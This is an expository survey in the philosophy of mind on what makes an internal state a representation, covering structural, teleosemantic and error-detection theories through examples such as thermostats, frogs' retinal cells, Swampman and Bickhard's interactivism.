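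Here the perceptual state doesn't depend on any particular stimulation, although the friend is in view and causes the perception throughout. Such a state would fail Gładziejewski's condition unless the perceiver could also use it when the friend was gone. The groove meets that condition but cannot show constancy, because it has no sense organs. Burge also warns against using constancy as an independent criterion, because its definition already uses the concepts of representation and perception. Constancy may be a good sign that perception has begun, but Ramsey wants an explanation of representing that doesn't take representation for granted.

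Ward's own proposal is about states that direct behaviour, and decouples them from particular behaviours instead of from stimuli.

### Detectors as very simple maps

Ramsey's verdict on neuroscience depends on a distinction between structural representations and detectors. Morgan's main objection is that this distinction is not real. Morgan starts from the psychologist C. Randy Gallistel's account, treating it as the most precise version of the structural view. According to Gallistel, an inner system represents an outer one if it matches the outer system's structure, the outer system causally maintains the match, and the inner system guides behaviour towards the outer one.

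Dretske's later account is almost the same as the map account, since it also requires a detector to guide behaviour because of what it responds to. It doesn't require a structural match, but Morgan argues that every detector has one automatically. For example, fruit flies have neurons whose activity varies with temperature, so the order of their activity levels matches the order of the temperatures. Even a detector that can only be on or off has a crude match. A dashboard oil light distinguishes fewer states than a fuel gauge, but Morgan thinks it is just as much a measuring instrument.

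Adding decouplability does not restore the distinction. Plants, like animals, have circadian clocks, chemical mechanisms with a cycle of about twenty-four hours that daylight keeps in step with the sun. The mallow *Lavatera cretica* turns its leaves overnight to face where the sun will rise, and can keep doing so for several days without sunlight. Its clock matches the cycle of day and night, guides behaviour and works while the sun is absent. Morgan accepts that the clock may be a representation, but concludes that structural representation, with or without decouplability, is not distinctive of minds.

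Morgan also accuses Ramsey of a double standard for expecting something like learning or inference from detectors while accepting a car steered by a rudder in a groove. The criticism seems fair, since the car does no more reasoning than a thermostat.

### Facchin's argument

In *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, Facchin draws a harsher conclusion from similar premises. Like Ramsey, Facchin assumes that detectors do not represent, and argues that some of them meet all four of Gładziejewski's conditions. If so, meeting the conditions is not enough to make something a representation.

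Structural resemblance is the easiest condition to meet. A thermostat contains a strip of two metals that gets longer as the room warms up. The strip resembles the temperature by O'Brien and Opie's definition, because each length corresponds to the temperature that produces it, and "longer than" corresponds to "hotter than".

For action guidance, the thermostat must also use the resemblance, and Gładziejewski and Miłkowski had argued that detectors do not. If the strip's lengths came in a jumbled order, so that it was longest at a middling temperature, the thermostat would work just as well as long as each length still triggered the right response. The match between "longer than" and "hotter than" therefore makes no difference to how well it works.

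Facchin replies that the order in time is the one order nobody can jumble. Suppose the room warms from 18 to 19 to 20 degrees while the strip goes through its states for 18, 20 and 19. When the room is at 19 degrees, the strip is in its state for 20, and the thermostat responds wrongly. The thermostat therefore works only if the sequence of the strip's states matches the sequence of temperatures, and Facchin counts this as using a structural resemblance. The argument covers every detector, because a state that occurred independently of a condition would carry no information about it.

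Decouplability looks harder to satisfy, since a thermometer cut off from the surrounding heat stops working. Facchin's examples are robots such as DidaBots, simple machines that gather cubes into clusters. They have sensors on their sides but none in front, so a robot that runs straight into a cube pushes it along without sensing it. When a side sensor responds to another cube, the robot turns away and leaves the first cube near the second. The sensors control the pushing while none of them is in contact with a cube, which Facchin classes as weak decoupling.

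For the strong form, Facchin uses a robot that Harvey and colleagues evolved in the 1990s to follow a moving target. One of the robot's touch sensors fed its own noisy output back into itself. When the robot had no contact with the target, this sensor made it spin to search for the target.

These robots are not enough to support Facchin's argument, because Gładziejewski's conditions must all hold for the same vehicle and the same object. The DidaBot's side sensors do not stand in for the cube in front, because their lack of signal correctly indicates that nothing is at the sides. The noise that makes the other robot spin has no structure matching the target's position or movement. In both cases, a sensor affects behaviour while out of contact with an object, but not by resembling that object.

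Facchin offers a robot, built by Bovet, that is supposed to meet all four conditions at once. It learned to find a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze, with units that registered mismatches between expected and actual sensory input. At the start of each trial, the robot had no causal connection with the reward. But the resemblance Facchin has established is between each unit and whatever triggers it, not between the units and the reward from which the robot is decoupled.

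A better example is an imaginary smoke detector on the ceiling of a building where fires also produce heavy toxic fumes. The fumes stay near the floor after the fire is out and never reach the detector. To keep the alarm ringing until they have gone, an engineer adds a capacitor, which stores electrical energy, between the detector's switch and the alarm. The capacitor charges while the fire burns, then slowly discharges and powers the alarm. A longer fire leaves more fumes and more charge, so the level of charge corresponds to the amount of fumes, although neither affects the other. If the two don't match, the alarm stops too early or too late. The engineer can also add error detection, using a timer and a heat sensor that silence the alarm if there was no fire. Facchin concludes that the capacitor meets all four conditions but is still only a battery for the alarm.

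In this case the vehicle does match the thing it is decoupled from. The conclusion then depends on an intuition about capacitors, which Facchin defends by arguing that Ramsey and Gładziejewski rely on similar intuitions. Someone could reply that this capacitor is a very simple model of fumes dispersing. Facchin answers that the timer and heat sensor do not change how the capacitor works. By Gładziejewski's standard, it was not a representation before the engineer added them, so adding them should not make it one. This is a good argument against making error detection a condition for representation. It does not work against someone who would have counted the capacitor as a representation from the start, though that person has to accept that some very simple devices represent things.

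Facchin also denies that showing that accuracy helps cause success, as Gładziejewski and Miłkowski do, is enough to establish that a state is a representation. A gun is more reliable the more closely its firing pin's position follows the trigger's, yet the gun represents nothing. Facchin adds that over-optimistic beliefs, which are certainly representations, can help people because they are inaccurate. These beliefs seem to show that a state can represent something even if its accuracy doesn't help cause success, although Facchin still regards that condition as necessary.

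### Using the relations

Artiga thinks that critics and defenders often talk about different things, because a system can use a structural match in several ways. On the weakest reading, a system uses its individual states, and the match helps to explain why each state occurs at the right time. Detectors meet this standard, and Artiga thinks Morgan and Facchin have it in mind. But someone who used a map this way would learn only that each dot goes with a city, whereas travellers also use the distances and connections between the dots. Artiga's second definition therefore requires a system to use the relations between its states as well as the states themselves.

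To check whether a system uses the relations between its internal states, one can change those relations, leave each state paired with its own object, and see whether the system does worse. Some crickets have cells that respond to the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose that such a cell fires fifty times as fast when it is on as when it is off, and a drug raises this to a hundred times. If the cell still comes on when, and only when, there is ultrasound, the cricket escapes as often as before, so the relation between the two firing rates makes no difference to its escape. By contrast, if the distances on a map change, a traveller who uses it gets lost, even though every dot keeps the name of the right city.

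This check also shows what is wrong with Facchin's argument about time. Nobody can change the order of a thermostat's states without pairing some of them with the wrong temperatures. The pairings fully explain the thermostat's success, and the match in time follows from them. Facchin would say that there is no real distinction here between indication and structural resemblance, since indicating a temperature is itself a case of structural resemblance.

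But the thermostat and the car still differ. In the thermostat, the changing room temperature puts the strip's states in the right order. The bends in the track don't do this for the car, so the order has to come from the groove. The capacitor is like the car in this respect. Once the fire is out, the fumes do not affect the charge, and the alarm stops at the right time only if the capacitor discharges at a suitable rate. If the groove represents the track, it is hard to deny that the capacitor represents the fumes.

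Some very simple mechanisms also meet the requirement that a system use relations. Bees, for example, learn to associate a flower's colour with nectar. Artiga imagines a child who paints all the flowers in a garden pink, so that the local bees learn to associate pink with nectar, while bees near a field of sunflowers learn to associate yellow with it. When the paint disappears, the garden bees can no longer find food reliably. An association between two inner states helps a bee only if it matches a lasting connection in the world. The bee therefore uses a relation, even though the mechanism may be just two linked detectors.

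Stricter definitions are possible. Shea requires some part of the system to be sensitive to the relation between the vehicles. The brain may have such a mechanism for tracking which features belong to the same object. On one hypothesis, the cells for "yellow" and "round" fire in time with each other when one object is both, and other cells respond to the timing. A definition could also require the system to perform a variety of mathematical operations on its vehicles, as a bee may do when it compares a stored view of a feeding place with what it sees now and moves to reduce the difference. The strictest definition adds offline use, and the rat's hippocampal map seems to meet it.

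Artiga doubts that even this definition supports the structural answer to Ramsey. Detectors have structural matches too, so the rat's map may be such a clear case of representation because of the features that the stricter definitions add. The main candidate is offline use, since anything that lets an animal deal with what is absent looks like a representation. Artiga also sees no reason to expect these features to occur together, so the strictest definition may describe a mixed collection of mechanisms rather than a real kind.

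The first doubt rests on overrating offline use. The robot that Harvey and colleagues evolved dealt with an absent target by spinning round, which we can explain without any representation of the target. A rat that compared routes in advance would choose badly if its cells did not match the routes. The match makes the offline activity useful, and Artiga agrees that offline reasoning probably requires such a match. The second doubt is harder to answer, but it matters less if representation is a loose family of cases, as Ramsey and Gładziejewski both believe. Even Miłkowski, Gładziejewski's co-author, argues in *Madness Rather Than Method* that one of the conditions is too strong in its original form and that structural representations are not the only genuine ones.

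Gładziejewski's account also depends on parts having functions. The steering wheel is supposed to turn the car in a way that suits the track, and the groove counts as wrong because it makes the wheel fail to do this. The car's builder gave the wheel its function, but nobody built the rat's hippocampus, so if a cell there can fail at its function, that function must come from something other than a designer.

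## Representations as states with a biological or learned function

Nobody designed the human heart, but biologists say that its function is to pump blood, and that a heart too diseased to pump still has this function. Philosophers who want to explain functions without a designer usually appeal to history. On this view, a part's function is what earlier parts of the same type did that caused natural selection to favour them. Hearts also make a noise, but our ancestors survived because their hearts moved blood, so the noise is only a side effect. Because the function depends on what past hearts did, a heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping.

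Teleosemantic theories explain content by functions of this kind, acquired through selection or learning. They allow for error in a way that purely causal theories do not. If HORSE has a function that concerns only horses, and a cow triggers it, cows do not become part of its meaning. The state has failed at its function, as a diseased heart fails at pumping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) stresses that these standards are meant to be descriptive. Calling a heart defective compares it with what earlier hearts did, and doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything.

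However, having a function is not enough to make something a representation. A heart has a function, but a failing heart isn't mistaken about anything. Teleosemantic theories must explain which functions make a state a representation, and Dretske, Millikan and Shea give different answers.

### Dretske: indicators that learning recruits

Dretske continued to require certainty for indication, so on his account a state cannot indicate something false. But a state can have the *function* of indicating something and fail to do so, and in 1986 Dretske proposed that misrepresentation is this failure.

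Dretske tried the idea on ocean bacteria whose tiny internal magnets respond to the earth's magnetic field and steer them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim upwards and die. Dretske saw that whether the magnets are in error depends on how we describe their function. They are wrong if they are supposed to indicate where there is little oxygen, but right if they are supposed to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case the bacteria die because the field no longer points to safety. Evolution seems to have favoured both functions, since the magnets indicate the sediment by indicating the field. Adding a second sense, such as one for light, would not settle the matter, because the function could then be to indicate *magnetic north or dim light*.

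Dretske's solution was to require learning. If an animal can keep learning new signs of the same distant condition, there is no fixed list of nearby signs that its inner state could represent instead. Philosophers dispute whether this works. The requirement also seems to imply that an innate perceptual system can never misrepresent anything. Dretske later appears to have dropped learning as a general requirement, while keeping it for the contents that explain behaviour.

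Dretske's 1988 theory explains how a state could acquire such a content. Suppose a light comes on whenever there is a peanut to an animal's right. One of the animal's inner states responds to the light, but at first has no particular effect on its movements. The animal happens to reach right while the light is on and gets the peanut. The reward strengthens the link between the state and the movement, until the state regularly causes the animal to reach right. According to Dretske, learning has recruited the state because it indicates a peanut on the right, and this makes it a representation of a peanut on the right. If the light later comes on without a peanut, the state misrepresents. What the state indicates also explains the animal's behaviour, because it explains why the state came to control the arm.

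### Recruited, but for what?

Ramsey considers Dretske's work the clearest and most sophisticated defence of the receptor notion, but thinks it still does not meet the job description challenge. Learning may well have linked the state to the arm because the state indicates peanuts. This explains how the link came about, but does not show that the state is now more than a causal relay between the light and the arm, like the firing pin in a gun.

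The paper *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* replies that a state can be more than a relay even if its job is to connect one specific input with one specific output. Researchers can test whether such a state does more by changing the information it carries while leaving its causal role alone. With Dretske's animal, an experimenter could move the peanut to the left. The light would still trigger the inner state, and the state would still trigger a reach to the right, but the animal would get nothing. The causal chain inside the animal is the same in both cases, so to explain why the reach succeeds in one and fails in the other, we also need to know how the state correlates with peanuts.

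This is a good answer to Ramsey's claim that we could drop all talk of content and lose nothing. But a gun can pass much the same test. If a branch catches the trigger, the firing pin moves as it always does, and the gun goes off when nobody wants it to. The pin's movement usually correlates with the owner's wishes, and that correlation explains the difference between this firing and a normal one, but it doesn't make the pin a representation of those wishes. Defenders of teleosemantics therefore need another difference between the animal and the gun, which may lie in how a system uses its states.

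### Millikan: what the consumer needs

For Millikan, every representation has a producer, which makes it, and one or more consumers, which respond to it. Selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers that hear the splash dive for cover. Diving helped earlier beavers survive when there really was danger, so the splash means that there is danger at that place and time. In general, a representation's content is the condition that had to hold for consumers to succeed in the way that explains why such consumers exist today.

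The splash need not be a reliable sign of danger. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, but the few that do explain why sperm exist. Similarly, many splashes could be false alarms, as long as danger was present often enough to make diving worthwhile. Millikan therefore avoids Dretske's demand for certainty.

Representations also come in sets, in which differences between signals match differences in the world. A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and other bees use the direction and length of the dance to work out where to fly. In Shea's example, two seconds of vertical waggling might correspond to nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. Because bees evolved to follow a general rule relating dances to locations, a dance at an angle that no bee has ever used would still have a definite content.

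Shea doubts that we can pick out the consumers in most brains, as we easily can when one animal signals to another. Brain areas send signals forwards, backwards and sideways, and behaviour comes from many states acting together. If we treat each area as the consumer of the previous one, its output is usually another representation, and explaining content by that representation's success would be circular.

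### Shea: how a system performs its task

Shea drops the requirement for a consumer and starts with what the whole system achieves. A *task function*, in his terminology, is an outcome that meets two conditions. The system produces it robustly, which means from a range of starting points and despite disturbances. And the outcome has a history that helps to explain why the system produces it: it helped the system's ancestors to reproduce, or feedback taught the system to produce it, or it has helped this particular organism to stay alive. (Deliberate design can also supply a task function, but Shea sets that case aside.)

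His simplest example is an imaginary machine that moves along a line to a charging point. One internal register, r, correlates with the machine's position, and another, t, with the position of the charger. The machine subtracts r from t and uses the difference to set the speed of its wheels, so that it stops when the difference is zero. Suppose the charger is at 10 and the machine starts at 4. The difference is 6, and the machine moves forward until r reaches 10. If a fault makes r read 2 too high, the machine stops at 8 and misses the charger. We can explain the failure by saying that r misrepresents the machine's position. Reaching 10 counts as success, and stopping at 8 as failure, because recharging at 10 has kept the machine running in the past.

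On this account, an internal state represents a condition if its correlation with that condition helps to explain, without relying on some further correlation, how the system performs its task function. The process that uses the state must also make sense given what the states involved correlate with. For example, subtracting r from t makes sense because one tracks the machine and the other tracks the charger. A structural match, like that between a rat's place cells and its surroundings, can take the place of correlation.

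Shea uses robustness to separate such systems from Ramsey's firing pin. The machine reaches the charger from many starting points, and continues towards it after someone pushes it off course. Each journey involves different signals and wheel movements, so a list of them would not show that every journey ends at the same place. A gun has no such pattern. This answers Ramsey better than the peanut test alone, because it gives a reason to treat the two cases differently. But Shea accepts that robustness comes in degrees. An animal with a single learned link between a light and a reach is not much more robust than a gun, so the answer gives only weak support in the very case that Dretske relied on. It works better for systems that combine several states, and Shea thinks accounts of this kind apply equally to deep neural networks, whose functions would come from training.

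### What does the frog's eye tell it?

Philosophers have tested all these theories on the frog. In experiments that Jerome Lettvin and colleagues published in 1959, frogs would starve surrounded by motionless food but would leap at any small object that moved like an insect. In the simplified version that philosophers use, a cell in the frog's retina fires when something small and dark moves past, which makes the tongue shoot out at that spot. The cell might represent a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing, and which snaps are mistakes depends on which of these it represents. When the frog snaps at a pellet on a wire, the cell is wrong if it means *fly* or *food*, but right if it means *small dark moving thing*. When the frog catches an edible beetle, the cell is wrong only if it means *fly*.

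Dretske argued in 1986 that a purely innate reflex of this kind has no determinate content, because evolution favoured indicating the moving speck as well as the fly.

Millikan holds that the cell represents food. The consumer is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue, and it fed earlier frogs only when the cell's firing coincided with food. This also explains why the cell represents something out in the world and not a pattern on the retina, since the light reflected from a fly did not feed the frogs. Critics reply that an infected fly, or a crow standing nearby, could also have stopped a snap from doing the frog any good. The content would then have to be something like *food that is not infected, with no crow nearby*. Millikan answers that the frog's visual system can't have the function of producing states that match such a complicated condition, since it receives no information about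 infections or crows. This reply is plausible, but it makes content depend more on what the eye can detect than one would expect if the consumer alone determined content.

The philosopher Karen Neander holds that the cell represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what the visual system can discriminate. When a frog snaps at a pellet, nothing in its eye has malfunctioned, so Neander sees no reason to say that the cell misrepresents the pellet. Shea objects that this content explains failure poorly. A toad that moves to a place full of inedible dark specks will do badly, and Shea wants to explain this by saying that the toad misrepresents the specks. The objection is not decisive. Someone who agrees with Neander can say that the toad sees the specks correctly, and does badly because its response to them no longer suits its surroundings.

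Shea thinks the cell represents something close to *fly*. Frogs catch flies robustly, and selection has favoured their doing so. The cell's correlation with flies directly explains how they catch them, whereas its correlation with small dark things explains this only if we add that such things are usually flies. *Food* would be too general, because frogs have other mechanisms for catching other prey. Since each cell directs the tongue to a different spot, each represents a fly at a particular place. Shea doesn't think the facts decide between *fly* and *flying nutritious object*, and uses the word "flyish" to cover both. He expects the content in such a simple system to be somewhat indeterminate.

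Fodor argued that selection can't determine which of these contents is correct. If nearly every small dark moving thing in the frog's past was a fly, frogs that caught small dark moving things also caught flies. Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and causes can differ even when they always occur together. Flies nourished frogs because they were food, not because they were small and dark. This seems right about why the reflex evolved, but it doesn't resolve the dispute with Neander. She can agree that frogs survived because they caught food and still hold that the eye's contribution was to pick out small dark moving things. Since all sides accept the same facts about what frogs do and why the reflex evolved, more experiments on frogs are unlikely to settle which content is correct.

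### Swampman

All three versions tie content to the past, so a creature with no past is a test case for them. The philosopher Donald Davidson described one in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him. This duplicate, Swampman, walks, talks and seems to plan his day just as Davidson would. But no process of selection or learning produced him, so teleosemantics appears to imply that at first he represents nothing, which many people find unbelievable.

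Millikan replies that members of a scientific kind must resemble one another for a reason. Human beings are alike because they share a history, whereas Swampman resembles them by accident. She concludes that he is neither a member of our species nor a creature with representations. Shea finds this reply incomplete because some generalisations about people don't depend on their history. If Swampman fell off a cliff, for example, he would fall exactly as a human being does. Millikan would still have to show that content, unlike falling, depends on history.

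Shea's own defence is that a simple system without a history has no standard of success. He imagines two swamp creatures, Catcher, which reliably catches moving objects, and Misser, which reliably lets them bounce off the edge of its hand. If a chance event rewires Catcher to behave like Misser, it might now be misjudging where the objects are, or judging correctly and succeeding at something new. Shea thinks that nothing in the creature's present make-up could determine which, until it has learned from feedback for a while. He therefore accepts that simple swamp systems start without content, but adds that they would soon acquire it. He leaves open whether conscious thoughts like Swampman's get their content in some other way.

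Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp*, agrees with Millikan that we can't simply assume that Swampman represents anything. But he thinks we can use the case the way neuroscientists use brain damage. If an animal performs a task just as well, and in the same way, after losing a brain area, it was probably not using that area. Richmond proposes to remove history from scientific explanation and see whether anything goes wrong. Davidson goes to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, and neither laboratory knows which man it has. Both study their subject's memory, navigation and perception with the usual methods, including models that attribute representations to him. Richmond sees no way in which the laboratory studying Swampman would do worse. If so, these explanations do not rely on selection history, and a definition of representation based on its role in science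 should leave history out. The argument still works if Swampman begins learning at once, because we can imagine sending him to the laboratory sooner.

Shea could answer that without a history, the second laboratory has no success or failure to explain. Richmond anticipates this reply and points out that scientists can try to explain why someone gets from one place to another more often than chance would predict, without first asking what evolution favoured. That is true, and it counts heavily against the idea that scientists need to know an organism's history before they can explain its abilities by its inner states. But the laboratories in the story already have a standard for correct answers, either from the tasks they set or from what they know about ordinary people. If they received the rewired Catcher instead, they could describe every step by which it moves its hand and still not know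 whether it had misjudged the object. Richmond's argument is therefore stronger against the need for history in explaining abilities than against its role in setting standards for error.

### Mistakes that the system cannot notice

None of these theories requires a system to be able to notice its own mistakes. On Millikan's account, a frog that snaps at a pellet misrepresents it as food, even if the frog can't tell pellets from flies and keeps snapping at them. The state is wrong because the pellet doesn't match the conditions under which earlier frogs fed. Shea explicitly rejects the view that an animal can represent only what it can discriminate.

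The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, to show that theories based on biological function can give a state a content very different from what the creature detects. A mutation makes kimus respond to red, and they climb a hill each morning towards the red of the rising sun. As a result, they avoid the snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for this reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's inner state means that there are no snorfs in that direction, and Shea accepts the same result for a sufficiently simple kimu. The state would then be false if a snorf waited on the hill, although nothing in the kimu responds to snorfs. Pietroski thinks it more natural to say that the state represents red.

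Misrepresenting is also different from malfunctioning. If missing a predator is much more harmful than fleeing from nothing, selection can favour a system that raises many false alarms and so is often wrong even when it works as it evolved to.

Learning brings the system closer to noticing an error, since an animal that reaches for a peanut and finds none may reach less often in the future. But in Dretske's theory, past rewards gave the state its function, and the state is false as soon as the light comes on without a peanut, even if the animal dies before its paw arrives. Bickhard rejects this approach to error, partly because he thinks a system's history plays no causal role in the system as it is now.

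## Representations as states whose errors the system can detect

If a frog's evolutionary history makes a cell in its eye mean *fly*, an observer who knows that history can say that the cell is wrong when it responds to a pellet. The frog doesn't know the history, so it cannot check the cell against it. In *Interaction and Representation*, Bickhard concludes that theories that base meaning on evolutionary history explain at most what a state represents for an observer. He argues that a state is a representation for the system that has it only if it can be true or false for that system, which requires system-detectable error, meaning error that the system itself can detect.

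### The argument from learning

Bickhard's *The interactivist model* (2009) starts from an old sceptical problem. To find out whether your representations are true, it seems you would have to step outside yourself and compare them with the world, which nobody can do. Many philosophers set this problem aside as insoluble, but Bickhard thinks a theory of representation must address it, because if the sceptic were right, nobody could learn from a mistake.

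1. People and animals learn from errors in their representations, and such errors also guide what they do next.
2. A system can learn from an error, or change course because of it, only if the system can detect the error.
3. So some systems can detect errors in their own representations.
4. Suppose that correlation, structural match or past selection fixes what a state represents. To detect an error, the system would have to compare what the state should represent with what is actually there.
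5. The system has no access to the correlation, match or history, so it cannot tell what the state should represent.
6. The system has access to what is there only by representing it, so the comparison would take for granted the very ability that needs checking.
7. So on these theories no system could detect errors in its own representations, which contradicts step 3.

Bickhard does not ask that a system catch every error. It is enough that it can catch some, "however fallibly and occasionally".

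Bickhard supports the fifth step with Millikan's counterpart to Swampman, a lion that pops into existence as an exact duplicate of one in the zoo. On a historical theory, only the zoo lion has states with content, yet the two lions behave exactly alike. He infers that content fixed by history can make no difference to what an animal does, including whether it notices a mistake. He also rejects Fodor's later theory, on which cows trigger HORSE only because horses do. A poison can trigger a cell by mimicking the chemical signal that normally triggers it. The poison works only because the signal does, and not the other way round, but the cell isn't mistaken about anything.

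Bickhard also objects to Dretske's claim that learning recruits a state *because* of what it indicates. He thinks this "because" cannot be causal, since the animal has no access to the correlation between its inner state and the peanut. That doesn't seem to follow, because the correlation affects the animal through its rewards even if the animal doesn't know about it. Reaching right when the light is on regularly gets the animal a peanut only if there is usually one there.

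### Interactivism

Bickhard's own theory, interactivism, begins with the fact that living things must keep themselves going. A candle flame does this to a small extent by melting wax and drawing in fresh air, but it can't do anything different if the wax runs out. A bacterium can switch between two activities, swimming while the sugar concentration rises and tumbling when it falls. For Bickhard, an activity serves a function if it helps such a system persist now, so he can call some activities failures without appealing to evolution.

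Larger animals often have to choose between actions. A frog that sees both a fly and the shadow of a hawk can flick its tongue or jump into the water. To choose, it needs internal states that indicate what it could do and what each action would lead to. Bickhard thinks representation begins with such states. A child who sees a toy block on a rug is a simple example of the process.

1. Looking at the block puts the child's visual system into a state that other surroundings would not produce. Bickhard calls this *contact* with the environment, and it does not yet represent anything.
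2. The state sets up an indication that the child could grasp something here, and that grasping would lead to a certain internal outcome, such as pressure signals from the fingers.
3. Grasping will have this outcome only if there is something solid within reach that is small enough to hold. The indication presupposes these conditions, and they are its content.
4. The child reaches out and closes a hand.
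5. If the pressure signals arrive, the interaction has gone as indicated. If the block is only a picture woven into the rug, they do not arrive, and the indication is false.

The child does not have to represent the conditions in the third step explicitly. Bickhard, in *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, calls them "dynamic presuppositions" because the activity presupposes them by depending on them. In the fifth step, the indicated outcome and the actual one are both states of the child's nervous system, so a difference between them can change what the child does next, such as looking again, without help from an observer. This is what Bickhard means by saying that the indication is false for the system itself.

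The account would be circular if the child had to represent the outcome to anticipate it. Bickhard compares an indication to a computer program's pointer, which holds the location of a routine without describing what the routine does. An indication can likewise point to a routine for grasping, and to the internal state in which the routine should end, without describing either.

Most theories treat the state in the first step as a representation of the block, because the block causes it. Bickhard thinks these theories confuse contact with content. On his view, the frog's cell helps to set up a representation of the chance to flick the tongue and eat, but doesn't itself represent a fly. He says that no state gets its content from its causes, so the disjunction problem never arises.

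Something like the problem returns, because a beetle or a worm may provide the same chance as a fly. Bickhard accepts that such contents are open-ended and counts this as a strength. To explain more specific contents, he borrows from the psychologist Jean Piaget. A block offers a child many interactions, and each leads to others. Turning it over brings the back into view, and dropping it makes it possible to pick it up again. This web of possibilities remains if the child puts the block in a toy box, but not if the block is burned. To represent the block is to have a stable web of indications of such possibilities. He gives a similar account of numbers, in which one part of a system keeps track of how another part works, for example that it tries an action three times before giving up. These are only outlines, and it is much easier to see how interactivism applies to grasping than to a belief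 about a distant star.

### Other ways to notice a mistake

The child with the picture of a block needs only a mismatch between two internal states to detect the error, and never compares the indication with the rug itself. Defenders of other theories can describe error detection in the same way. For example, the person who mistakes a cow for a horse walks closer and hears it moo. The sound triggers COW, and the person cannot go on applying both COW and HORSE to one animal. Even if past learning fixed what each state means, the person doesn't have to consult that past to notice the conflict. The two states only need to be connected so that one tends to drive out the other.

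Bickhard would call this circular, since it checks one representation against another. It would be circular if the check had to guarantee truth, but he asks only for fallible detection. Missing pressure signals are no guarantee either, because the child's fingers may be numb. The fifth step of his argument therefore demands too much. A system can register that a state is wrong without access to whatever gives the state its meaning. The argument does show that neither a correlation nor a history by itself enables a system to notice errors, so a theory that relies on either has to add a way to do so.

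### Is an indicated action enough?

Gładziejewski, in *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*, thinks that interactivism needs an addition. He agrees that representations guide action, but denies that guiding action is enough to make a state a representation. He argues that once we know a state can lead to an action, and that the action succeeds only under certain conditions, calling those conditions the state's "content" adds nothing to the explanation.

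Gładziejewski's counterexample is a simulated agent that Randall Beer described in 2003. Objects fall towards the agent from above, and it moves sideways to catch circles and avoid diamonds. A small network, which Beer produced by simulated evolution, controls its movements. While an object falls, patterns of activity that would lead to catching and to avoiding seem to compete until one wins. Beer found no state in the network that consistently tracked circles or diamonds, and nothing that worked as a model of the surroundings, so he concluded that the agent had no representations. But on Gładziejewski's reading of interactivism, the competing patterns are representations, because they precede an action, can lead to it, and whether they succeed depends on what is falling.

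Whether this refutes Bickhard depends on what an indication requires. In *The interactivist model*, merely starting an activity presupposes that conditions are right for it. Beer's patterns seem to qualify by that standard, unless they are excluded because a simulated agent has no life to maintain. In *Interaction and Representation*, an indication must also point to an internal outcome, so that the system registers whether the outcome occurs. Nothing in Gładziejewski's description suggests that Beer's agent does this. The stricter version also answers Ramsey better. A firing pin leads to an event that may or may not suit the gun's owner, but nothing in the gun specifies an outcome and then responds if it fails to occur.

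### Detecting that an action has failed

Gładziejewski's remedy is to combine Bickhard's idea with a match between the representation and the world, so error detection is only one of his four conditions. In the self-steering car, the groove is wrong when the car acts on a different track from the one its action needs. The car cannot compare the two tracks, but it can detect that it is not getting through.

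Gładziejewski describes two ways to build in error detection, both starting with the car that tries out grooves on a miniature track before it sets off. In the first design, sensors on the car's sides send a signal whenever it bumps into a wall. After a certain number of bumps, a detector stops the car and restarts the miniature trials to find a better groove. In the second design, the miniature car has sensors that record its distance from the walls during the trial. The full-sized car has sensors of the same type, and a comparator stops the car if their readings differ too much from the recorded ones. This second car could detect that its groove was wrong before it hit anything.

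### Error as incoherence

A row of bumps signals to the car that its action has failed, but the car cannot check whether its bump sensors are right. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, argue that feedback this simple does not amount to detecting a representational error. Their example is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed by closing a valve when the engine runs too fast. The governor corrects the speed but never checks whether its own measure of the speed is accurate.

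A more advanced controller could have two independent speed gauges. If one reads 100 revolutions a minute and the other 140, at least one is wrong. The controller can register the difference and respond, for instance by relying on neither gauge until they agree. Bielecka and Miłkowski think that a system becomes sensitive to the accuracy of its states by checking them against several sources in this way. The system then detects error as incoherence among its own states.

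This proposal bears directly on the job description challenge. In Dretske's example of the singer and the glass, the meaning of the words made no difference to whether the glass broke. According to *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms*, an earlier chapter by Bielecka and Miłkowski, error detection makes truth and falsity causally relevant. Suppose one of the two gauges reads 140. If the engine is running at 140, the other gauge agrees, but if it is running at 100, the gauges disagree and the reading affects the controller differently. The reading's effect therefore depends on whether it is accurate, even though the gauge is in the same physical state in both cases. Strictly, the controller responds to the other gauge and not to accuracy itself. But if the gauges are independent, they will rarely agree unless both are right, so their disagreement is good evidence of a mistake about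 the engine.

Detection of this kind doesn't have to be conscious. Bielecka and Miłkowski point to experiments in which people learn to hold back a response to signals that the experimenters have masked from awareness. Over time they do the task better, though they can't say what they got wrong. If the brain corrects a false state here, it does so without the person's knowledge. So the requirement is much less demanding than Davidson's view that a creature can make a genuine mistake only if it can recognise the mistake.

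### Buckner's forward-looking theory

In these accounts, a state's content is already settled when the system detects an error in it. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, uses error detection to settle the content as well. He starts from a dilemma for Dretske, who took a state's content to be fixed during the period when learning recruited it. If the state must correlate perfectly with its object during that period, then nobody makes mistakes while learning, which is plainly false. If a weaker correlation is enough, the state also correlates with other things, and nothing determines which of them is its content. Buckner instead defines content by where learning is heading. In a given environment, a state's content is the property that the state would probably come to indicate better if properly working error correction changed it.

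Suppose that a plastic decoy on a pond triggers someone's inner state DUCK. Because of earlier learning, DUCK leads the person's brain to predict floating, quacking and feathers. The decoy floats but makes no sound. This difference between predicted and received input is a prediction error, and it leads the brain to change what triggers DUCK, perhaps by giving more weight to quacking and less to floating. DUCK may still respond to some decoys, so it currently correlates best with *duck or decoy*, but each correction makes it a better sign of ducks. On Buckner's theory, it therefore already means *duck*, and applying it to the decoy was a mistake.

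This deals with Fodor's objection to learning periods, which was that a cow in the dark would have triggered HORSE even during the lessons. Buckner can agree and add that the cow's moo would have led to a correction, which would have made HORSE a better sign of horses.

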